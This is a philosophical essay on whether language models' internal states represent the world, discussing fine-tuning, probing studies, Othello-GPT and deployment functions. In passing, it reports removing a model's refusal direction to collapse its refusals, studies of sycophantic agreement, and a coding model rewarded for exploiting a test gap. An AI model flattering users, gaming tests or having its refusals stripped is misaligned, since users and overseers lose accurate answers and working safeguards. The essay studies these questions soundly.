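The chats are like the pellet an experimenter dangles in front of a frog. The labels depended on who had written each article, and the models learned to rely on features that go with AI authorship in the news but more often with human authorship in the chats. Shea would presumably say that the state has the function of tracking authorship, because training reinforced correct judgments of authorship, and that it misrepresents many of the chats. Someone who followed Neander could say that it tracks a certain style of writing and represents the chats correctly. On either view, training on the labels gave a new role to a state the models already had.

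### Other comparisons of base and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning seems to leave largely unchanged how a model's internal states distinguish true statements from false ones. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the Llama and Mistral model families. For each base and post-trained model, they computed a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. The base and post-trained directions were very similar. In Llama, a probe trained on the base model classified the post-trained model's states about as accurately as that model's own probe, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six sets of statements. Steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own.

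Fine-tuning can, however, change a direction substantially when it teaches a behavior that the base model mostly lacked, such as refusing harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the post-trained Llama model's own "refusal direction", its refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98 to 1 percent. When they instead removed the base model's refusal direction from the post-trained model, it still refused 95 percent. Post-training also seems to have developed new representations of facts. States copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but states copied the other way often failed.

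*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) qualifies the idea of a fixed truth direction. It compares ordinary falsehoods with sycophantic ones, in which a model goes along with a user's mistake. Probes transferred between the two much better in base models than in chat models, though not especially well in either. Post-training moved the states for sycophantic falsehoods away from the states for other falsehoods.

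*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks at individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, post-training left the heads that retrieve an answer almost unchanged. The ten strongest heads that carry a user's stated opinion had more than twice as much effect in the post-trained model as in the base model. This looks a good deal like selection, because training strengthened parts of the network that already existed and did something useful. But those parts carry information about what the user thinks, which is a problem for the claim about Canberra. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show whether raters' preferences were responsible.

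Training on a narrow subject has a more obvious effect on internal states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on something specific, such as false facts about baking cakes. They subtracted each model's states before this training from its states afterwards, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. When they added this difference to a baking model's states as it answered a request for a joke, the model wrote about methods for baking cakes. An AI agent that could see such results identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

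These traces are poor candidates for content about the world. The difference shows up whatever the web page is about, so it doesn't make any condition in the world more probable, except perhaps that the model has had a certain kind of training. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by always being ready to predict text about cakes. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, so we should be careful about drawing conclusions about chatbots from narrowly trained models. Laubrock's experiment is probably less vulnerable, because the 2,000 judgments came with ten times as many ordinary conversations.

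### If the information was already there, was the state selected?

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that selection never creates the variants it favors. Natural selection works on mutations that arise for other reasons, and fine-tuning likewise works on states that arose in pre-training. On this view, we should expect the information to be present before fine-tuning.

The dog that learned to find cocaine could smell it before meeting the trainer. Training made the dog sit when it smelled cocaine, without improving its nose. That seems to be enough to give the dog's response to the smell a new function, showing where the cocaine is. This fits Dretske's theory, in which learning recruits a state to control behavior because of what the state already indicates. Fine-tuning that changes only the readout could do the same for a state about Canberra.

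Shea's theory also allows for it, because feedback only has to stabilize a behavior whose success the state helps to explain. The copies of OLMo 2 trained on correct labels come close to meeting this condition. Training stabilized correct judgments of news articles, and information the base model already carried helps explain both those successes and the failures on the chats.

The opposing case starts with the meaning of "kept" in the third premise. In Laubrock's experiment, the information about authorship in the states for the text survived equally well with correct labels, random labels and no labels, so its survival did not depend on its usefulness. If a state about Canberra would have survived fine-tuning just as well without any questions about capitals, it is misleading to say that fine-tuning kept it because it tracks capitals.

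A critic can add that the function belongs to the readout rather than the internal state, because fine-tuning explains why the later layers respond to the state as they do, but not why the state exists. Similarly, cutting a new key to fit an old lock doesn't explain why the lock has the shape it does.

The disagreement is about what a function is supposed to explain. On the usual selected-effects account of hearts, a function has to explain why the thing that has it exists, so a change in readout isn't enough to give a state a function. In Dretske's theory, it only has to explain why the state now has a certain effect, and a change in readout can be enough for that. Dretske's version seems better suited to language models, because training can't preserve a passing internal state, only the weights that determine which state occurs and what it does. But using his version means rewording the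 third premise. Besides keeping and strengthening states, fine-tuning puts existing ones to use, and "selection" describes that only loosely.

Even a strict critic has to account for the states at the end of the prompt. They are internal states too, like the states for the text, and fine-tuning changed them a good deal. If a vector near the answer now leads the model to answer "True" for true statements because training favored correct answers, that vector could have been selected in the ordinary sense, though it would occur later in the processing than the state for the words "Bokaro" and "China".

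The timing is a bigger problem for the argument about preference tuning. In the models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, most of the changes came during supervised fine-tuning, and the repair of the negated statements was complete by the end of that stage. Training on examples can still depend on the facts if the people or programs that produced the examples chose answers because they were true. But these results provide no evidence that raters' preference for true answers brought a previously unused state into use.

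### Moving a state towards the facts or towards the words

Even if fine-tuning has put an old state to use, the information the model now relies on might still concern which words go together. Williams asks both whether later processing responds to the relations between a model's states and whether the match between those relations and something outside the model explains why the model succeeds. He says that distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

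His proposed experiment addresses the second question by adjusting the states in one layer to better match the real relations between countries and capitals, and separately to better match the statistics of the words. If the model relies on the states' match with the facts, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second. Weakening the match with the facts should also reduce performance more than weakening the match with the word statistics.

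What counts as better performance depends on how the model was trained. For a base model, Williams would measure how much probability it gives to the words people actually write. For a model fine-tuned with human feedback, he would measure how many of its answers are true. Moving a base model's states towards the facts might make it better at predicting words, even those of people who get the facts wrong. That would suggest that the model works out the facts first and then adjusts for the speaker.

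The second measure seems less revealing. If researchers push the state for Australia towards Canberra and the readout responds to that state at all, the model will probably say "Canberra" more often, and that will count as an improvement whatever the state was tracking before. Applying both measures to both versions of the model would rule out the choice of measure as the reason for a difference between the versions.

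### A map inside the model

The best-known attempt at something like this concerns geography. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used probes to recover the locations of places from a model's states. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues asked whether models use that information. They trained probes to recover the latitude and longitude of cities from two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then gave GPT-Neo prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of", changed its state for the city partway through the network, and checked which word it predicted next.

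When Chen and colleagues moved the states away from the cities' true coordinates, accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving them towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 points. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. But if losing 50 points took it to nearly zero, it had been right about only about half of the cities. That left plenty of room for improvement, so perhaps the model lacked something other than better coordinates.

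In a related test, the researchers moved the state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to name the country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, though not by enough to change its final choice. Random changes to cities' states had no such effect on the classifier's accuracy. This is decent evidence that later processing responds to whatever the probe detected.

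The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show that the model relies on a match between its states and the Earth's surface. As Williams points out, both models had only been pre-trained, so their success should depend on whether an answer is probable, not on whether it is true. More importantly, Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival explanation by moving the states towards or away from the statistics of the words to see whether that made at least as much difference.

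Later work shows that this omission is serious. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied the same kind of probe to *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words each word appears with, without running the place names through a language model. For almost 40,000 places, the averaged vectors for the words in a name accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 87 percent for the states of Llama-2-7B. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 79 percent on the places they covered. One reason is that places in the same region share vocabulary. For instance, names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*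 (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and predicts from word co-occurrence alone how well a probe can recover coordinates.

So when Chen and colleagues moved a state away from a city's true location, they probably also moved it away from the words that go with that location. The problem is worse because their test question asked only for the country. Barenholtz calculated that predicting a place's coordinates from its country alone would account for about 96 percent of their variation. Learning which words go with each country could therefore produce most of the map, as well as answers such as "Japan".

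All of this is consistent with the claim that the states carry information about places. Static word vectors carry it too, because people write differently about different parts of the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's first premise is that information reaches a model in this way. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a model of the world. Llama's states were considerably more precise, with half of the predicted locations within about 760 kilometers of the right place, compared with about 2,450 kilometers for the Wikipedia vectors. But the result does mean that we can't infer that a state is about places, as opposed to words, from a successful probe or from damage along the direction the probe finds.

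Nobody seems to have published the full comparison that Williams proposed, though it looks feasible, at least on small open models. Static word vectors could serve as the rival target that Chen and colleagues lacked, and questions about countries like Australia and Nigeria could provide cases where the words and the facts point to different cities. Running the comparison on the same model before and after fine-tuning for accuracy would show whether the training had changed which of the two the model relies on.

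## Whether the function could come from elsewhere: pre-training, history and designers' purposes

Jumbly Grindrod thinks fine-tuning is too small a part of a chatbot's training to decide whether its internal states have content. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, he calls it "a relatively marginal procedure". On many language tasks, GPT-3 did better before any fine-tuning than earlier models did after it, and such performance makes people wonder whether language models mean anything by their words. Grindrod finds it odd that the answer should depend on a step that contributes so little to the performance.

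Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has no bearing on whether its states have content. This seems right. A single cell in the visual cortex does nothing impressive, but its states still have content. A dog's nose took millions of years to evolve, but a few weeks with a trainer give the dog a state with the function of locating cocaine.

Grindrod could also make the point using Shea's theory, on which we attribute content to explain success and failure. If pre-training already supplies most of the information behind a chatbot's correct answers, as Laubrock's experiments suggest, content that depends on fine-tuning may have little left to explain. But fine-tuning also changes what counts as success. "Almaty" is a mistake when a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Kazakhstan today, even though it would be a good way for a base model to finish a sentence about the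 capital in a newspaper article from 1995.

Grindrod also argues that pre-training can't give states content about the world. A model could learn from a huge body of text in an elaborate artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. It would probably predict the next token well and write convincing new text, but there would be nothing for its states to be about.

The example shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee content, but it leaves open whether predicting ordinary text can produce it. The invented text carries no information about anything outside itself, so the first condition for content fails regardless of function. Similarly, frogs that had evolved in a world without flies wouldn't have states about flies, but that is no reason to doubt that ordinary frogs do.

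### Meaning from the linguistic community

Grindrod thinks philosophers should have applied theories of language to what chatbots write, instead of theories of mental content. He doesn't conclude that this writing is meaningless, and he tries out two theories of language on it.

The first comes from Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. *Producers* deal with the thing directly and can add to the information. *Consumers* can only draw on it, but they still use the name in the full sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, including "Canberra", which has many producers among the city's residents.

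The second is Millikan's account of language. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, persist because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. A word's meaning on a given occasion comes from this history, not from what the speaker has in mind. An ant whose trail happens to spell a word has not reproduced it because of its usefulness to speakers and hearers. Grindrod thinks a language model more or less does reproduce words for that reason, because pre-training makes it sensitive to the factors that led people to use them before.

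On either theory, the word "Canberra" in a model's output could name the city without any fine-tuning, whatever the model's internal vector for the word is about. Evans's consumers have to store information about the thing they name. If a model does that too, we can ask whether the stored information has the function of tracking the city or only what people write.

### What prediction alone can select

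Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a second, more tentative argument that pre-training can give some states functions concerning the world. They note that there are far more sentences than facts. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 common ways to say what a country's capital is. A model that memorized every sentence would need 10,000 entries, while one that stored the capitals and the wordings separately would need 250. Since a model has limited room, training should favor states that track the facts behind the sentences.

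Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a more exact version. Let W be the relevant state of the world, C the text so far, Y the next token, and X what the model's way of sorting situations preserves about W. The lowest average loss the model can reach is

H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state of the world. The second is how much knowing the state of the world would still help predict the next token, given the text so far and what the model has preserved. It is zero only if the model distinguishes all the situations in which people write differently.

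Suppose that half the towns people write about are on the coast. After "From the window you could see the", the next word is "sea" 90 percent of the time for a coastal town and 10 percent of the time for an inland one, and otherwise it is "hills". A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of town can do no better than give each word 50 percent, for an average loss of 0.693, while one that does can reach 0.325. A model can therefore lower its loss by working out from the earlier text whether the town is on the coast, even though nobody scores it on geography.

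The theorem describes the best possible predictor, which training may not find. It also covers only the distinctions in a model's predictions, which Dalla Riva separates from its internal states. A bigger problem for the claim about Canberra is that prediction rewards a distinction only if it affects what people write. If the parliament moved to Sydney and nobody noticed, people would go on writing the same things, and a model that treated the two situations alike would predict their writing just as well.

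Pre-training also scores predictions the same way for novels as for guidebooks. A state that helps predict "sea" in a guide to Brighton helps just as much in a novel set in a resort that doesn't exist. The state may therefore have the function of tracking where the text places a town, whether or not the town is real.

### Othello-GPT

The best evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color.

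In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the model was given no rules or board. A program generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. After training on them, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

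A fairly complex probe could recover what was on each square from the model's internal states, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. Simpler probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why. The earlier probes classified discs as black or white, but the model represents them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A simple probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 percent of the time.

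Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. In 1,000 positions, they changed the model's states by adding a vector meant to switch one disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. They compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the model's most likely moves and counted the mistakes. The model averaged 2.72 mistakes without the added vector and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had found similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

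Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, because they arose by helping the model predict legal moves. A state that marks a square as "mine" when it is "yours" misrepresents the board, and the model may then predict an illegal move.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) looked for similar board states in seven families of models and found further support for the idea. The board states don't explain everything Othello-GPT does, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model sometimes works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and does so more often towards the end. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites evidence that the model also relies on thousands of narrow rules. But changing the board states late in the game still changed the model's predictions,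 so it probably uses several methods at once.

### Why a board game may not generalize

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that games are a special case. Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, and every move is either legal or illegal. Most text has none of these features, so they expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited domains.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the further worry that the rules of Othello amount to "a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. This seems to be a serious problem, because the moves determine the board, so a state that summed up the moves correctly could not be wrong about the position. A state that correctly summed up everything written about Canberra could still be wrong about the city, since the parliament could move while the texts stayed the same. And since a program generated the games,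 there were no physical discs for the model's states to be about. At most, the states are about positions in an abstract game, and it is as hard to say whether these positions lie outside language as it is to say whether numbers do.

The game lists also contain no mistakes, whereas ordinary text is full of mistakes that reflect its writers' false beliefs. If the lists had come from people, some of whom had misremembered the board and made illegal moves, the best predictor would have tracked what the players thought was on the board, much as preference tuning can favor states that track what raters believe.

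Othello-GPT still helps answer one common argument. In 2021, Patrick Butlin argued that next-token prediction is a task within language, about how words relate to one another, and so doubted that language models' outputs could be meaningful. Grindrod, who agrees about pre-training, notes that Butlin has since modified his position. The problem with the 2021 argument is that what the training score measures doesn't by itself establish what the model's internal states are for. A model can predict moves by keeping track of the board, just as frogs leave more offspring by catching flies.

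Williams raised a better objection, that the match between a model's states and the text might fully explain the model's success. Flies fed frogs directly, but a seaside town affects a model's loss only through what people write about it. Preference tuning is also indirect, since it relies on a rater's label. But a rater can at least reject a sentence for being false, and nothing in pre-training does that.

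### What fine-tuning would add

Even if pre-training is enough for Othello boards, and perhaps for a few other subjects, fine-tuning still matters wherever predicting text and telling the truth lead to different answers, as with "Almaty" in an old newspaper article. It may also matter where they lead to the same answer but text gives only a weak signal. Dalla Riva's examples include whether a proof is valid and whether a program works, which can barely affect the next token even when they matter a lot to the person using the answer.

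Dalla Riva treats later training as a second set of tasks mixed in with the first. Let s₀ be how strongly ordinary text distinguishes two situations, s₁ how strongly the added tasks distinguish them, and ε the smallest difference that has any effect on the model. The added tasks then have to make up more than this share of the mixture:

(ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

If s₀ is 0.001, s₁ is 0.2 and ε is 0.02, the share is about 10 percent. On this picture, a fairly small amount of training can be decisive for a distinction that barely shows up in text. This is another reason to think that a marginal procedure might make a fundamental difference.

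Dalla Riva tested the idea on tiny models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. When the training code had no brackets, the models predicted code with shuffled brackets as well as they predicted correct code. When a tenth of the training code had brackets, they predicted correct code clearly better, and the gap grew as the share increased. The experiment shows that exposure to a distinction in training matters, but because the models were trained only on next-token prediction, it doesn't test whether rewarding true answers has the same effect.

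Selection may also occur without involving the next-token loss or a rater's preferences. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, mentions in a footnote that a language model's function is ambiguous, because developers train it to predict tokens but also keep or discard it according to what it can do. Suppose a company pre-trains ten base models with different recipes, tests them on factual questions, and builds its next model on the best-performing recipe. Accuracy then helps explain why that recipe survives, even though no weight update depended on it. This process also involves competition between real variants, which gradient descent on a single model lacks.

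Competition between training recipes probably can't do much to give the state about Canberra a function, since one question among thousands would hardly ever decide which recipe wins. It could do more to give a function to whatever makes a model good at capitals in general. Dalla Riva analyzes this sort of competition with equations from evolutionary biology, but doesn't claim that commercial developers meet the conditions for using them.

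### The same weights with a different history

If functions come from history, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and discuss two thought experiments modeled on Swampman.

In *Swamp LLM*, a new model's random weights turn out, by an extraordinary coincidence, to be exactly those of a finished chatbot. The new model names Canberra as Australia's capital as reliably as the original does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that none of its states has content, because without a history of selection nothing makes some of its answers successes and others failures. They add that its states carry no information about the world, because no causal chain connects them to it. This isn't obvious if carrying information only requires that one thing change the probability of another, since the new model's states match the world's capitals as well as the original's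 do, though only by chance. A short period of fine-tuning would start to give those states functions.

In *Lucky Pre-Training*, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to have the same weights as a chatbot that was also fine-tuned. The lucky model's states have only the content that pre-training can provide, so the verdict depends on the argument from pre-training. If the chatbot's state is about Canberra only because raters preferred true answers, the same vector in the lucky model is not about Canberra.

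The drawback of this verdict is that no experiment on the two models could reveal the difference in content. They would give the same answer to every prompt, and every probe and intervention would have the same result on both. If we attribute content to explain what a model does, it is hard to see what the twin's additional content explains. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that it explains why the twin is accurate, since training corrected it, whereas the lucky model gives true answers by chance.

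Coincidences like these will never happen, but Søgaard describes a case that might. Suppose a pre-trained model is already so good that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. Its developers put both versions online, and people copy them and then copy the copies. If only fine-tuned models have content about the world, then whether one of these identical files has it depends on which version it descends from, which Søgaard thinks is absurd.

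How likely the case is depends on the method. It would hardly ever arise with DPO, because training starts by pushing the model further towards the preferred answer, however strongly the model already favors it. It could arise with GRPO, because the reward has no effect when every answer in a group earns the same. But then fine-tuning hasn't kept, strengthened or put to use any state, so Coelho Mollo and Millière should say that the two versions have the same content. Selection matters to them, not whether a model has been through a procedure called fine-tuning.

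In another of Søgaard's cases, which is harder to dismiss, one company fine-tunes a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another fine-tunes a copy to be socialist, and the resulting models are identical. Both companies' training changed the model, and a theory that bases functions on history implies that the same state could have different functions in the two copies. Whether that is absurd depends on what one already thinks about functions. Few people find it absurd that a banknote is genuine and a perfect forgery is not, though they too differ only in their history.

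### What people use the model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal from a 2026 conference, avoids these cases because it doesn't rely on etiological functions, which come from a thing's history. It starts from the fact that AI systems are artifacts, which people make and use for their own purposes. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. So a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

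Nobody designs a model's internal states, and Hurshman has argued that a network's parts can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do. The proposal's reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it survive. So forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, if a company wants a chatbot to answer questions correctly, and one of the chatbot's internal states helps it do so by carrying information about capitals, then carrying that information is the state's function, whether or not anyone knows the state exists.

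This proposal would settle several of the earlier cases. Swamp LLM's states would have functions as soon as somebody used it to answer questions. The lucky model's states would have the same functions as its twin's if people used both models for the same purpose. The proposal would also help with the case in which the raters all believe that Almaty is the capital of Kazakhstan. The company's users want the actual capital, so a state that leads the chatbot to answer "Almaty" fails to perform its function, even if training rewarded it.

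The proposal's main claim is that deployment functions fit interpretability research better. Researchers look inside models to predict and fix failures, and they usually want to know how the parts contribute to the tasks people now use the model for. For instance, someone who uses a chatbot to detect AI-written text wants to know why it fails, even if training never rewarded it for succeeding. On a theory based on selection, such failures are side effects, but on the deployment account they can be malfunctions.

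But much of this research is about behavior that nobody wants from a model. When training rewards a coding model for exploiting a gap in a test, the model may develop a state that tracks where the gap is. Researchers would naturally say that the state represents the gap, and would want to find it for that reason. Selection explains why the state is there and what would make it wrong. No one deployed the model to exploit tests, so it is unclear how the state could have a deployment function.

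The account also has its own problem with identical copies. Suppose two people run copies of one chatbot, one to answer geography questions and the other to write alternative history in which Sydney became Australia's capital. The same vector could then have the function of tracking Australia's actual capital in the first copy but not in the second. A single user could even change the function mid-conversation by asking for a story.

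### Whose content is it?

If a state gets its function from what people want the system to do, its content seems parasitic on what is in their heads. Harnad thought the same about the meaning of a program's symbols. Such an account also relies on intentions, which teleosemantics was supposed to avoid.

However, this dependence is weaker than it is for the print in a book, because nobody has to interpret the vector. People decide what the whole chatbot is for, but researchers can discover, or get wrong, which of its states help it serve that purpose and what information those states carry in doing so.

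Content that comes from training also depends on people, but only on what they did, which can't change afterwards. On the deployment account, what a state is about can change whenever people change their minds, even if the model and its past stay the same. A company that wants to know why its chatbot gives wrong answers may not care about this difference. For someone who asks Harnad's question, it is a good reason to prefer selection, even though selection denies content to the lucky model.

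### Søgaard's classification

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions and defends a sixth. He asks whether language models have "semantic understanding", which is more than Coelho Mollo and Millière claim for them, but most of the positions also apply to internal states.

| Position | What connects a model to the world | Defenders named by Søgaard include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the model handles only the forms of words | Bender and Koller |
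| 2 | Nothing, though the model does capture how meanings relate to one another | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | An internal structure that matches the structure of the world | Pavlick |
| 4 | A chain of communication leading back to the things people talk about | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Feedback from people, so that only chatbots are connected | Butlin (in 2021), Coelho Mollo and Millière (in 2023) |
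| 6 | Both internal structure and outside causes, in base models as well as chatbots | Søgaard |

The fifth position doesn't fit Coelho Mollo and Millière well. They suggested in their 2023 preprint that a model might learn the standards of a game from records of play, and they now argue that pre-training can be enough in some domains. They also require both internal and external factors, since a state must carry information inside the model and have the right history. Grindrod is closest to the fourth position, although he writes about a model's outputs. Deployment functions don't fit anywhere in the table, because they depend on what people do with a model after making it.

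Søgaard suggests that different concepts may be connected to the world in different ways, with colors depending more on internal structure and proper names more on chains of communication. "Canberra" is a proper name, so on this view a base model could already be connected to the city through the people who wrote about it. Such a chain can explain which city an internal state is about, but not why the state would become wrong if the parliament moved before anyone wrote about the move. To become wrong in that case, the state also needs a function that depends on where the parliament is.
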